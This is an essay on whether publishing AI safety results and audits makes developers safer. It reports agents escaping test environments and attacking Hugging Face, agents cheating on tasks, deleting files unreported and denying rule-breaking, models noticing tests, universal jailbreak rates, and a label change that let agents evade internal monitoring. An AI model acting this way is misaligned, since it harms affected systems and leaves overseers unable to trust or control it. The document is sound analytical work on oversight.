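The company may have good reasons to do this. A model with unreliable safeguards is less likely to help a terrorist if the public cannot use it. But other dangers begin before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, and California says that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections during training and experiments. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it.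 A system card mainly describes the version that customers get, so even a very good one might not have covered this attack, the most serious known incident of the year.

The governance framework does not fill this gap. In it, OpenAI says its process covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, but does not say which cases.

### Greater danger, stronger reasons to mislead

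A developer has the strongest reason to mislead when its model is most dangerous. When the risk is small, honesty can be the better choice. Suppose an honest report about a small risk has a 5% chance of leading to a delay that would cost the company $1 billion. The expected cost of honesty is $50 million. If a misleading report has a 30% chance of being discovered, and discovery would do $2 billion of damage to the company's reputation, the expected cost of misleading is $600 million.

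Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is large and a close rival is about to overtake the company. An honest report has an 80% chance of causing a delay, which would cost $10 billion, so honesty costs $8 billion on average. The chance of discovery is still 30%, and discovery would bring both the delay and the damaged reputation, so misleading readers costs $3.6 billion on average. A company that cares only about money would therefore mislead readers, and a $1 million fine would not change that.

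Employees who want to believe that their model is safe may accept weak evidence for it and write a misleading report without meaning to. Outside criticism could help them notice, but as development speeds up, outsiders will have less time to check each report and companies will have more secrets to protect. Developers may also leave more of the writing to AI. An AI system that writes plausible reports with errors that a hurried employee misses is worse than one that writes obviously bad reports, because nobody will rely on the second.

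Reports could also improve. If they matter more, companies may put more work into them, and governments and rivals will read them more carefully. AI could repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than a human team can. Recent behavior is also mildly reassuring, because OpenAI published the Critical rating and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk. But the public sees only the bad results that companies disclose, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often companies conceal them.

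If critics attack a flawed report more harshly than a missing one, other developers will learn to publish less. When a company discloses a mistake in training, critics could also ask its rivals whether they made it too. The AI Safety Index does not seem to reward silence. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, and all but Alibaba received failing grades. Those grades may partly reflect missing information, which would give the companies a reason to answer next time. Mistral objects that the index penalizes developers who let customers download a model and add their own safeguards.

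### Security as a reason for silence

Some findings should stay secret, at least for a while. Suppose a developer testing an unreleased model finds a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that banks use. Publishing the method of attack would let criminals use it before the banks fix their systems, but if the developer says nothing, the banks have no reason to hurry. The developer could instead tell the government first, then announce that a weakness exists without naming the algorithm or describing the method.

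Outsiders could not check such an announcement directly, and it would be good publicity for a model that nobody can buy yet. But a government security agency, which has nothing to sell, could confirm the finding. Readers could also see whether the developer replaced its own encryption, because a company that had invented the danger would have little reason to do so.

The US government has been secretive about its rules as well as its findings. It has finished the framework for testing frontier models under the June executive order, but the Center for AI Safety notes in its newsletter that the White House is not releasing it publicly. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reports that the secrecy has united safety advocates and opponents of regulation in opposition. Officials might reasonably hide particular test questions, or a method that would reveal how the government breaks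 into computers. It is harder to see how knowing which models the government tests, or what happens when one does badly, would help an attacker, and this information would be useful to developers and the public.

An outsider can start by asking what an attacker could do with the missing information, and who else could check it:

| Information withheld | Value to an attacker | Who could check it in confidence |
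|---|---|---|
| A method for breaking widely used cryptography | Very high | Government security agencies |
| Questions from a test on biological weapons | Some | An independent biosecurity expert |
| How OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments | High until OpenAI fixes the flaws, then lower | California's attorney general |
| Astra's tier for loss of control | Almost none | California's attorney general |
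| Which models the White House framework covers | Little | Members of Congress |

A developer's other choices can help readers judge whether it is really withholding details for security. If it is, it should also withhold flattering details that are equally dangerous. Readers should be suspicious if it explains exactly how its safeguards stopped one attack but cites security when asked about another that succeeded. The developer should also be able to say when the danger will pass. Security researchers commonly give a software company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. A developer could similarly set a date for describing an incident, after the repairs are finished, and outsiders could hold it to that date.

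Security is a much better explanation for withholding information from the public than from an investigator. OpenAI had a good reason not to publish instructions for escaping its test environment. But if, as California alleges, it also refused to give the attorney general detailed information about all of its incidents, it was more likely afraid of a lawsuit than worried about security.

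## Have developers changed after safety results were published?

Outsiders have now scored, ranked and tested the main AI developers often enough to check whether the developers responded. Companies disclosed more when researchers asked them to, though some of that increase didn't last. Some recent models are much harder to misuse than earlier ones, but much of that progress came before the best-known comparisons were published, at companies that were already working privately with testers. Nobody has yet shown that publishing a result made an AI system safer in actual use.

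### Three rounds of transparency scores

The clearest response so far is in what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These averages are hard to compare because the researchers changed their method for each edition.

The 2023 scores covered ten companies and used only public information. In 2024 the 100 questions stayed the same, but companies were asked to submit reports, and 14 did. A company could now earn points by revealing something it had never published. Wan and colleagues say that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions, and that every company scored in both years disclosed some. New information accounted for about half of the points for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

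This is the best evidence that an outside assessment changed what AI companies publish, because the researchers can identify the particular facts that companies newly disclosed. Some companies also set up internal procedures for collecting the information, so they may have learned something from the exercise, as the water suppliers perhaps did. But the request for a report may have had more effect than the previous year's low scores. Much of the new information had little to do with safety. It concerned the people who prepare training data, the computing power used in training, and the rules for users. Several companies gained points by saying that they used no human labor for their data.

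The researchers rewrote the questions for 2025 and added companies that disclose little, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Six of the 13 companies did not submit a report. Any of these changes could have lowered the average even if no company became more secretive.

Following the same companies removes one of these problems. Five large developers appear in all three editions:

| Score out of 100 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
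|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

Their average fell by about 11 points between 2024 and 2025, compared with 17 for the whole index, so the change in companies explains only part of the drop. Anthropic lost a few points, which may be because it did not submit a report in 2025. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports and lost far more, so either the new questions were harder for them or they had become less open. Some of the drop certainly came from reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score of 66 in 2025 was still much higher than its 25 in 2023.

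Amazon started with the lowest score of the five and kept nearly all of its gain, while Meta started with the highest and lost the most. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a very high one, which would fit both cases. xAI scored only 14 in its first appearance, so its score in the next edition will be a good test of this explanation.

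### Safety grades and White House promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added only two, which makes the two editions easier to compare. Eight companies received grades in both. Meta rose from D to D+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept the same grades.

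This is a poor record for an index that aims to make companies improve. In Chatterji and Toffel's study of environmental ratings, the companies with poor ratings improved the most, but here three of the four companies with a D got worse. Z.ai's grade fell even though it was one of the five companies that answered the institute's survey, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The grades are also only a rough guide to what companies did. OpenAI's grade fell even though it ranked first in risk assessment, where the institute credits it with broader tests and more outside testing. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, could have lowered a company's grade even if its older practices hadn't declined. Several companies had also weakened their promises to pause. Meta improved partly by publishing a more detailed safety framework, but it might have done so without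 getting a D, since the institute notes that several developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

Public promises have not guaranteed good reporting either. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on outside testing and protecting their models from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, though a company that scored zero may have excellent security that it has not disclosed. The study scored each company once, so it provides a baseline but cannot show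 whether any company changed in response.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Better reporting helps the public only if it leads to better protection. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the research organization that wants developers to publish results with and without safeguards, tested four leading models against the same attacks. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

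Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 chosen by an expert. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five areas. They also estimated what it would cost an attacker with FAR.AI's tools to find one by random search:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost of finding one |
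|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The two best models may still be insecure despite their zeros. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards a month earlier. But the gap between the models is so large that flaws in the test are unlikely to explain all of it.

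Anthropic and OpenAI reached this level without the leaderboard. Timm and colleagues tested two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in them either. They attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defense, which the two companies began deploying in mid-2025.

xAI's record before the launch was mixed. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model did about as badly or worse. Even the improvement in biology is uncertain. FAR.AI used an automated system to judge the answers, and a check by human experts showed that it missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked every time would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. It cannot have missed them evenly, since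 it did find ten on Grok 4.3, but a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in hacking, where it missed 11%.

FAR.AI sent the companies an uncensored version of the report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix the faults. Neither xAI nor Google appears to have announced a fix since. Google has released newer models, and Gray Swan, the firm that tested Astra's resistance to hidden instructions, has published results for one of them. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2% chance of success. Gray Swan used different attacks and a different measure from the July tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so although the new result looks much better, the two aren't directly comparable. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out, which would allow a direct comparison.

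For public safety, the weakest model matters most. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, points out that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try another. If all four models were equally useful to an attacker, who chose the cheapest one to break, an attack would cost $58. That price would stay the same if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break. It would rise to $278 if xAI fixed Grok, and to more than $14,000 if Google fixed Gemini too. A leaderboard that only encouraged the two leaders to compete would therefore improve their scores but do little to protect the public. A fifth model with weak safeguards could also keep the price low, whatever these four companies did.

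### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 tests and reports on 78 models. It writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The test that attracted the most attention measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

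| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tracker's purpose, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), is partly to help developers agree on common safety standards and partly to help businesses judge the risk of using a model. It is only a few days old, so no developer has had time to respond with a new model. (Gray Swan has also tested safeguards for OpenAI, whose model came first. That is a reason for others to check the result, though not evidence of bias.)

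The UK AI Security Institute published a related finding in July, early enough for developers to have reacted. It gave five models hacking challenges with clear rules and counted how often they broke them, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. All five broke the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. Most of the models would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

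The three OpenAI models give some idea of the trend before publication. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With 475 runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance, so OpenAI does not seem to have been making much progress on this test.

OpenAI's results since then have been mixed. Astra never cheated in OpenAI's own hacking test, but it attacked outside targets in 12% of runs in the institute's later hacking test. GPT-6.2 Astra then did extremely well on Gray Swan's test, which mostly involves ordinary office and programming work. These tests measure different things, so their results can't show a trend. The institute could learn much more by repeating its July test on the newest models.

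Even if the new models did much better, the July report would be only one possible reason. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on another UK evaluation, in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online. A company whose agents are attacking real systems has good reason to train them differently, even if no government institute publishes test results.

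### Government findings with and without names

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. DeepSeek almost certainly knew about this finding, since it named the company and came from a government. FAR.AI tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (2026), its account of the results, says unskilled attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak developed for the previous model still worked unchanged.

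DeepSeek had little to lose by ignoring these findings. American officials are unlikely to buy its models however safe they are, and many of its users care more about price than safety. DeepSeek also lets people download and change its models, so a determined attacker could remove an improved safeguard, which makes safeguards less valuable to both the public and DeepSeek.

In the spring of 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users of the four most popular AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tried to get plans for either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four services produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Gliha and Freeman (2026) note in *Generative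 AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that the investigators had bypassed the services' safeguards.

GAO's public summary named the four services but called them Platforms A to D in the results. This may have been fair, because GAO gave different services different tasks, and a ranking would have been misleading. But customers cannot tell which service did worst, and no company has to explain a particular failure. Company officials generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety, but nobody can check that promise. In terms of the action cycle, Congress can use the results to consider an industry-wide rule, but buyers can hardly use them.

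### Private reports and public ones

Some of the best-documented improvements in safeguards followed private testing. In 2025 FAR.AI found serious weaknesses in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4's safeguards against misuse, including for biological and chemical weapons. FAR.AI reports in its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), that it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks.

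The UK AI Security Institute has done this kind of work for longer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of its researchers, says the team had spent two years working with most of the leading developers, including OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Davies reports that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every leading model it tested, but that finding one had become much harder for some models, taking seven hours instead of ten minutes after six months of improvements. More capable models were not generally much more resistant, so Davies credits the developers' engineering work.

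Some developers' models have also improved after safety findings were published. FAR.AI and its collaborators tested whether models would try to persuade people of extreme views, such as support for terrorism, then tested newer models in early 2026. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT and Claude had improved and now almost never complied with the most extreme requests. Google's models had become worse, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the test without a jailbreak.

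OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all have read the earlier results, but only OpenAI and Anthropic improved, which suggests that publication alone isn't enough. Publication may have helped only at companies that already wanted to fix the problem, or OpenAI and Anthropic might have fixed it anyway.

| Fault | How it became known | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 | FAR.AI told the developers privately | The developers worked with FAR.AI to reduce the risks |
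| Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Privately, through Amazon and the US government | Anthropic blocked it within three weeks, under a government order |
| Willingness to persuade people of extreme views | Researchers published results | GPT and Claude improved, while Gemini got worse |
| A jailbreak of an earlier DeepSeek model | Already public | It still worked on the next model |
| Universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI told the developers, then published | Neither developer appears to have announced a fix |

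The better results for private reports in this table come from an unfair comparison. Testers and developers choose which private cases to disclose, and neither has much reason to disclose a warning that the developer ignored. The private successes also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which improved on the public test of persuasion as well, and DeepSeek might have ignored a private warning too.

A developer that fixes a problem after receiving a private report may do so partly because it expects the public to hear about the report later. In that case, the public will see only a company that cooperated willingly. Nobody outside these private discussions knows how often that happens.

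A developer can usually learn what is wrong from a private report, which can include the exact method of attack that a public report should leave out. Publication adds pressure by letting outsiders compare companies, ask why a fault is still there and choose a different supplier. They have been able to do this with the leaderboard since July, but there is no sign yet that a large customer or a regulator has used it against xAI or Google.

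Publishing a defense may help more than publishing another failure, because a developer with a bad score already has a reason to improve, and a rival's description of a working defense makes improving easier. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards based entirely on methods that developers were already using and had described publicly. xAI could copy several of them, such as separate filters for requests and answers.

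### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Gray Swan's tracker reports a cheating rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker cannot have caused the difference, because Google released Neon about two weeks before the tracker came out. The two models may be different kinds of product, since Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. If Gray Swan had published the 62.8% rate a month before Neon's release, the disclosure would have looked very successful.

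Rapid turnover of models makes this mistake easy. Each new model has different training, abilities and safeguards, and any of these could explain why it scores better than the old one. Outsiders also tend to publicize the most striking failures. Some of these are partly due to bad luck, so the next model would probably do better even if the developer changed nothing.

Laws can change around the time safety results are published, which makes it hard to tell why a developer improved. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard on July 29, 2026, and the EU's AI Office could enforce its rules from August 2. If Google had strengthened Gemini's safeguards that August, nobody outside the company could have said whether it was responding to the leaderboard, the law or both. The same problem applies to Gray Swan's tracker, which came out a month before New York's law takes effect.

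The small number of companies would limit even a careful study. Suppose researchers picked two of the four companies on the leaderboard at random, published only their results, and later found that only those two had improved. That would be the strongest evidence such a study could give that publication works, but it could still be due to chance. If two of the companies were going to improve anyway, the researchers would have a one in six chance of picking exactly those two, because there are six possible pairs.

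Rivals also read one another's results. If OpenAI fixed a fault after reading about it in a report on Grok, the comparison group would improve too, and publication would seem to have had no effect. Jin and Leslie suggested that something similar happened with the restaurants outside Los Angeles.

### A study that could isolate the effect

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing which faults to publish instead of which companies. Suppose evaluators test models from six developers in five areas, such as biology, hacking and cheating, and find a fault in each of the 30 combinations. They report all 30 faults privately to the developers on the same day, so every developer has the information it needs to fix them.

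The evaluators then pick half of the faults at random and tell the developer that they will publish those results, with the developer's name, in 30 days. For the other half, they promise to publish nothing for six months. After 90 days they test the same models again, using questions the developers have not seen, and count how many faults in each group are gone.

Both groups would face the same laws, news and competition, and most companies would have faults in both. A large difference between the groups would therefore be good evidence that publication matters. That difference would include any fixes developers made before publication to avoid embarrassment, which a study starting on the publication date would miss.

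One round would detect only a large effect. If developers fixed about half of the private faults, they would have to fix about 85% of the published ones for the difference to stand out clearly from chance. Four rounds over a year would give 60 faults in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 17 percentage points. These figures hold only if developers fix each fault separately. A new filter that stopped several kinds of misuse at once would make the difference harder to detect, so the evaluators should choose areas that need different fixes.

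SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested Astra's biology safeguards, has already shown how to do the repeated testing. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, that SecureBio now regularly gives released models. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, the results for models from ten developers were mostly flat, so a sudden change after publication would be easy to see.

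The harmless prompts are important because a developer could block every dangerous request by making its model refuse to discuss biology at all. They also showed the clearest change of the month, when one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of them to 57% and so became more useful to biologists. A study that counted only refusals of dangerous requests would have missed this change.

Evaluators can test public models without much help from the developers, but they would have to accept some limits on what they publish. Six months is a long time to keep quiet about a serious fault, and evaluators would need an exception for any fault that criminals began to exploit. They would also need the developers' help to find out whether the fixes made anyone safer. A developer could search its records for real attempts at misuse before and after each fix, and let an outside researcher check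 how many had succeeded. This would not show whether the people stopped by a fix had gone to another company's model.

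## Would required tests and outside checks make disclosure work better?

Publication can fail for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers avoid tests they expect to fail | Require the tests | Expensive trials, some of which will reveal little |
| Developers publish only favorable runs | Register tests in advance and report every run | Paperwork, and less freedom to change a test partway through |
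| Readers cannot compare developers | Set common test conditions | Work to agree on the tests and keep replacing them |
| Readers cannot rely on developers' own reports | Let outsiders verify them | Exposure of company secrets, and time from scarce experts |
| A bad result has no consequences | Set thresholds that trigger an action | Delays, including for some models that were safe |

### Rules for testing

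SB 53 lets developers design their own tests, and Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a duty to publish the results makes companies less willing to test. If the law also required the tests, a developer could no longer avoid a bad result by not testing.

The law would have to be fairly specific. If it required only "a test for biological misuse", a developer could comply with a short quiz. A stricter rule might require testing a version of the model that does not refuse, a minimum number of hours of expert effort, and a second round of testing with the safeguards on.

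The timing of required tests also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A developer that tests only the finished model cannot see such a change happen. If the duty to test begins at release, a model that stays inside the company might never undergo the required tests.

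The main objection to required tests is that legislators would choose the wrong ones. Models can improve enough within months to make a test outdated, and developers would have less reason to look for dangers not listed in the law. Legislators could list the risks and let an agency choose the tests, but the agency would have to compete with developers to hire experts.

A developer could still run a required test ten times and publish only the best result. Suppose a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests, and each run uses a fresh sample of 100. On average, the best of ten runs will show about 6%. To prevent this, developers could register each test before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. They would state the model version, the number of runs, how they will count refusals and what result would change their conclusion. They would then report every run, which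 in this example would mean ten results averaging about 10%. Reuel and colleagues also suggest registration to record decisions that a published score doesn't show.

However, a rigid plan could discourage useful follow-up tests, such as OpenAI's second browser test of Astra. Developers should be free to add tests, provided they label them as additions. A developer could also try several versions of a test in private, then register the one on which its model did best. This problem is harder to prevent, and detecting it would require access to the company's internal records.

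Even complete results are hard to compare if every developer tests differently. Scores reported under the same name can also come from different tests. Reuel and colleagues cite GPT-5's 99.4% score on "MATH", which came from MATH-500, one of a family of mathematics tests. Governments could supply common tests. Trump's June executive order directs federal agencies to develop benchmarks for models' hacking abilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). But readers could use these benchmarks to compare developers only if the agencies or the developers published the results.

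Reuel and colleagues say that standard reporting checklists duplicate work and that few people have adopted this kind of documentation. Their own system collects information that is already public and accepts incomplete entries. This saves developers work, but the system cannot recover test settings that nobody published.

The strongest objection to a common test is that every developer will train its models to pass it. An evaluator can keep the questions private and replace them often, as Gray Swan does with its private tests, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are fair.

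### Reviewers inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet, so they cannot see how the developer uses it internally or whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system. In an embedded assessment, independent reviewers work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can test its internal systems, question its staff and read its incident logs.

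METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity that Anthropic's software had labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's activity a different label, which let it avoid the monitoring. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to notice this gap. It also found a bug that left some helper agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

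Anthropic's quick fix is good evidence that an outside check can improve a safeguard. It is weaker evidence that publication helps, because Anthropic acted on a private finding, though it may have expected METR to publish it.

The second assessment followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August instead of the planned two. They could ask staff how OpenAI had compiled its data and request a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

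These were small projects, and the developers had agreed to host them. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to invite reviewers when they expect a favorable result. They recommend keeping reviewers in place continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised reviewers ongoing access, including desks and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised employee-like access. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

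Embedded reviewers could learn trade secrets, and supervising them takes staff time. Their notes could also be used as evidence in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. A developer that volunteers for a review therefore takes a legal risk that a less open rival avoids.

The reviewers may also become too friendly with the company or hope to work there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and making them wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised. Such rules would be harder to apply in AI safety because so few people have the necessary skills.

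Other industries have long used resident inspectors. American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present, and every nuclear power plant has at least two. But those inspectors work for agencies with legal powers. METR's public report on its Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for responding if the company had refused to fix a fault. Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to report serious faults to a named senior employee, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to the government.

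### How much the reviewers should publish

A developer will usually accept a private review more readily than a public one, but a private review gives outsiders nothing to act on. Charnock and colleagues set out four options:

| What the reviewers publish | What the public can judge | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, including whether a review took place | Lowest |
| A statement that the review took place | Who was reviewed, when and for what purpose | Low |
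| A summary | The main findings, recommendations and limits of the review | Moderate |
| A detailed report | The methods and evidence behind the findings as well | Highest |

Much of the case for keeping safety reviews private depends on the reviews being voluntary, because developers may refuse a review whose findings will be published. Suppose ten developers each have ten serious faults that a review would find. If the findings stay private, eight developers agree to a review and fix half of their faults, or 40 in all. If the reviewers publish a detailed report, only five agree, but public pressure leads them to fix 70% of their faults, or 35 in all. If the law required all ten to undergo a published review, and they also fixed 70%, they would fix 70 faults.

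A possible compromise is an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings after seeing them but still requires a public statement that the review took place. This would make silence more revealing than it is when the developer has agreed from the start to publish nothing, since readers then learn nothing from the missing report. Under an exit clause, skeptical readers will suspect bad news because the developer could have allowed publication and chose not to, as in the theory of unraveling. Less skeptical readers might simply see that independent experts had reviewed the company and feel reassured.

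The pilots gave developers considerable control over what was published. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms, though the published report explained how much the redactions mattered. METR also used its Anthropic findings in a broader report on four developers. It did not need their approval to publish, but it removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

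Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Reviewers would have the final say over the text, and developers could remove only sensitive information. Developers would also have to say which recommendations they will adopt and report their progress.

Amodei has proposed similar limits, under which a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. But it could remove "commercially sensitive" information, which would nearly always include a serious fault in its main product. Such an agreement should define that phrase narrowly or let someone other than the developer decide what it covers.

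### The White House Accord's auditors

Six companies have promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members overseeing the results. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

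Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

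These commitments do not guarantee that the public will see the auditors' findings. Under the accord, auditors report to the board committee, and the White House's December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, does not mention publishing the findings. A company could publish them voluntarily, but it could also satisfy the accord by announcing its plan and keeping the audit private.

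A private audit could still be useful, since a board can replace a chief executive who ignores it, but much depends on who the auditors are and what they examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its review. The objection is sound, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

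Under the timetable, the companies may hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are in place, and the companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor could correctly report that a developer had met a standard that was too low.

### "Trust but verify" in California

California's SB 53 also starts with developers' own rules. *Trust but Verify* defends this by arguing that developers have much of the technical expertise, but it relies on government bodies to check developers' disclosures.

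The design makes sense when nobody knows which precautions work best, but so far it relies more on trusting developers than on checking their work. California does not yet have a routine way to find out whether a developer's tests were any good. *Trust but Verify* itself says that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. California also has to decide how detailed the safety frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first.

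Reviewers embedded at AI developers could do some of the missing verification. Developers already send California summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and the reviewers could check the evidence behind those summaries each quarter.

The state would still have to find independent people to do the work. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, though they don't mean that anyone acted improperly. A ban on hiring anyone with ties to a developer would therefore exclude many of the best candidates.

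### Thresholds that trigger an action

Verification can show that a result is bad without giving the developer a reason to improve it, whereas a threshold would provide one. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI says it will not let its models' reasoning become any harder to monitor than Astra's. That promise would be easier to enforce if it set a numerical limit.

A rule could require a monitor to catch at least half of a model's deliberate errors in an experiment like OpenAI's, and bar the model from unsupervised work inside the company if the monitor caught fewer. Astra would fail by a wide margin, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to make its model easier to monitor, whether or not customers cared.

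A threshold of half is hard to justify, because nobody knows which figure would make a model safe enough, and a monitor that catches 51% of errors is not very reassuring. A developer that passes gains nothing by improving further, and one that is about to fail has a strong reason to dispute the test. Holden Karnofsky made a similar point about Anthropic's old promise to pause. Someone other than the developer should therefore run any test with serious consequences.

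A regulator could avoid some of these problems by scaling the consequences to the test results. For example, its review before release could range from five days for a model with strong results to 30 days for one with weak results. A developer would then gain from each improvement, and a small error in the test would matter less.
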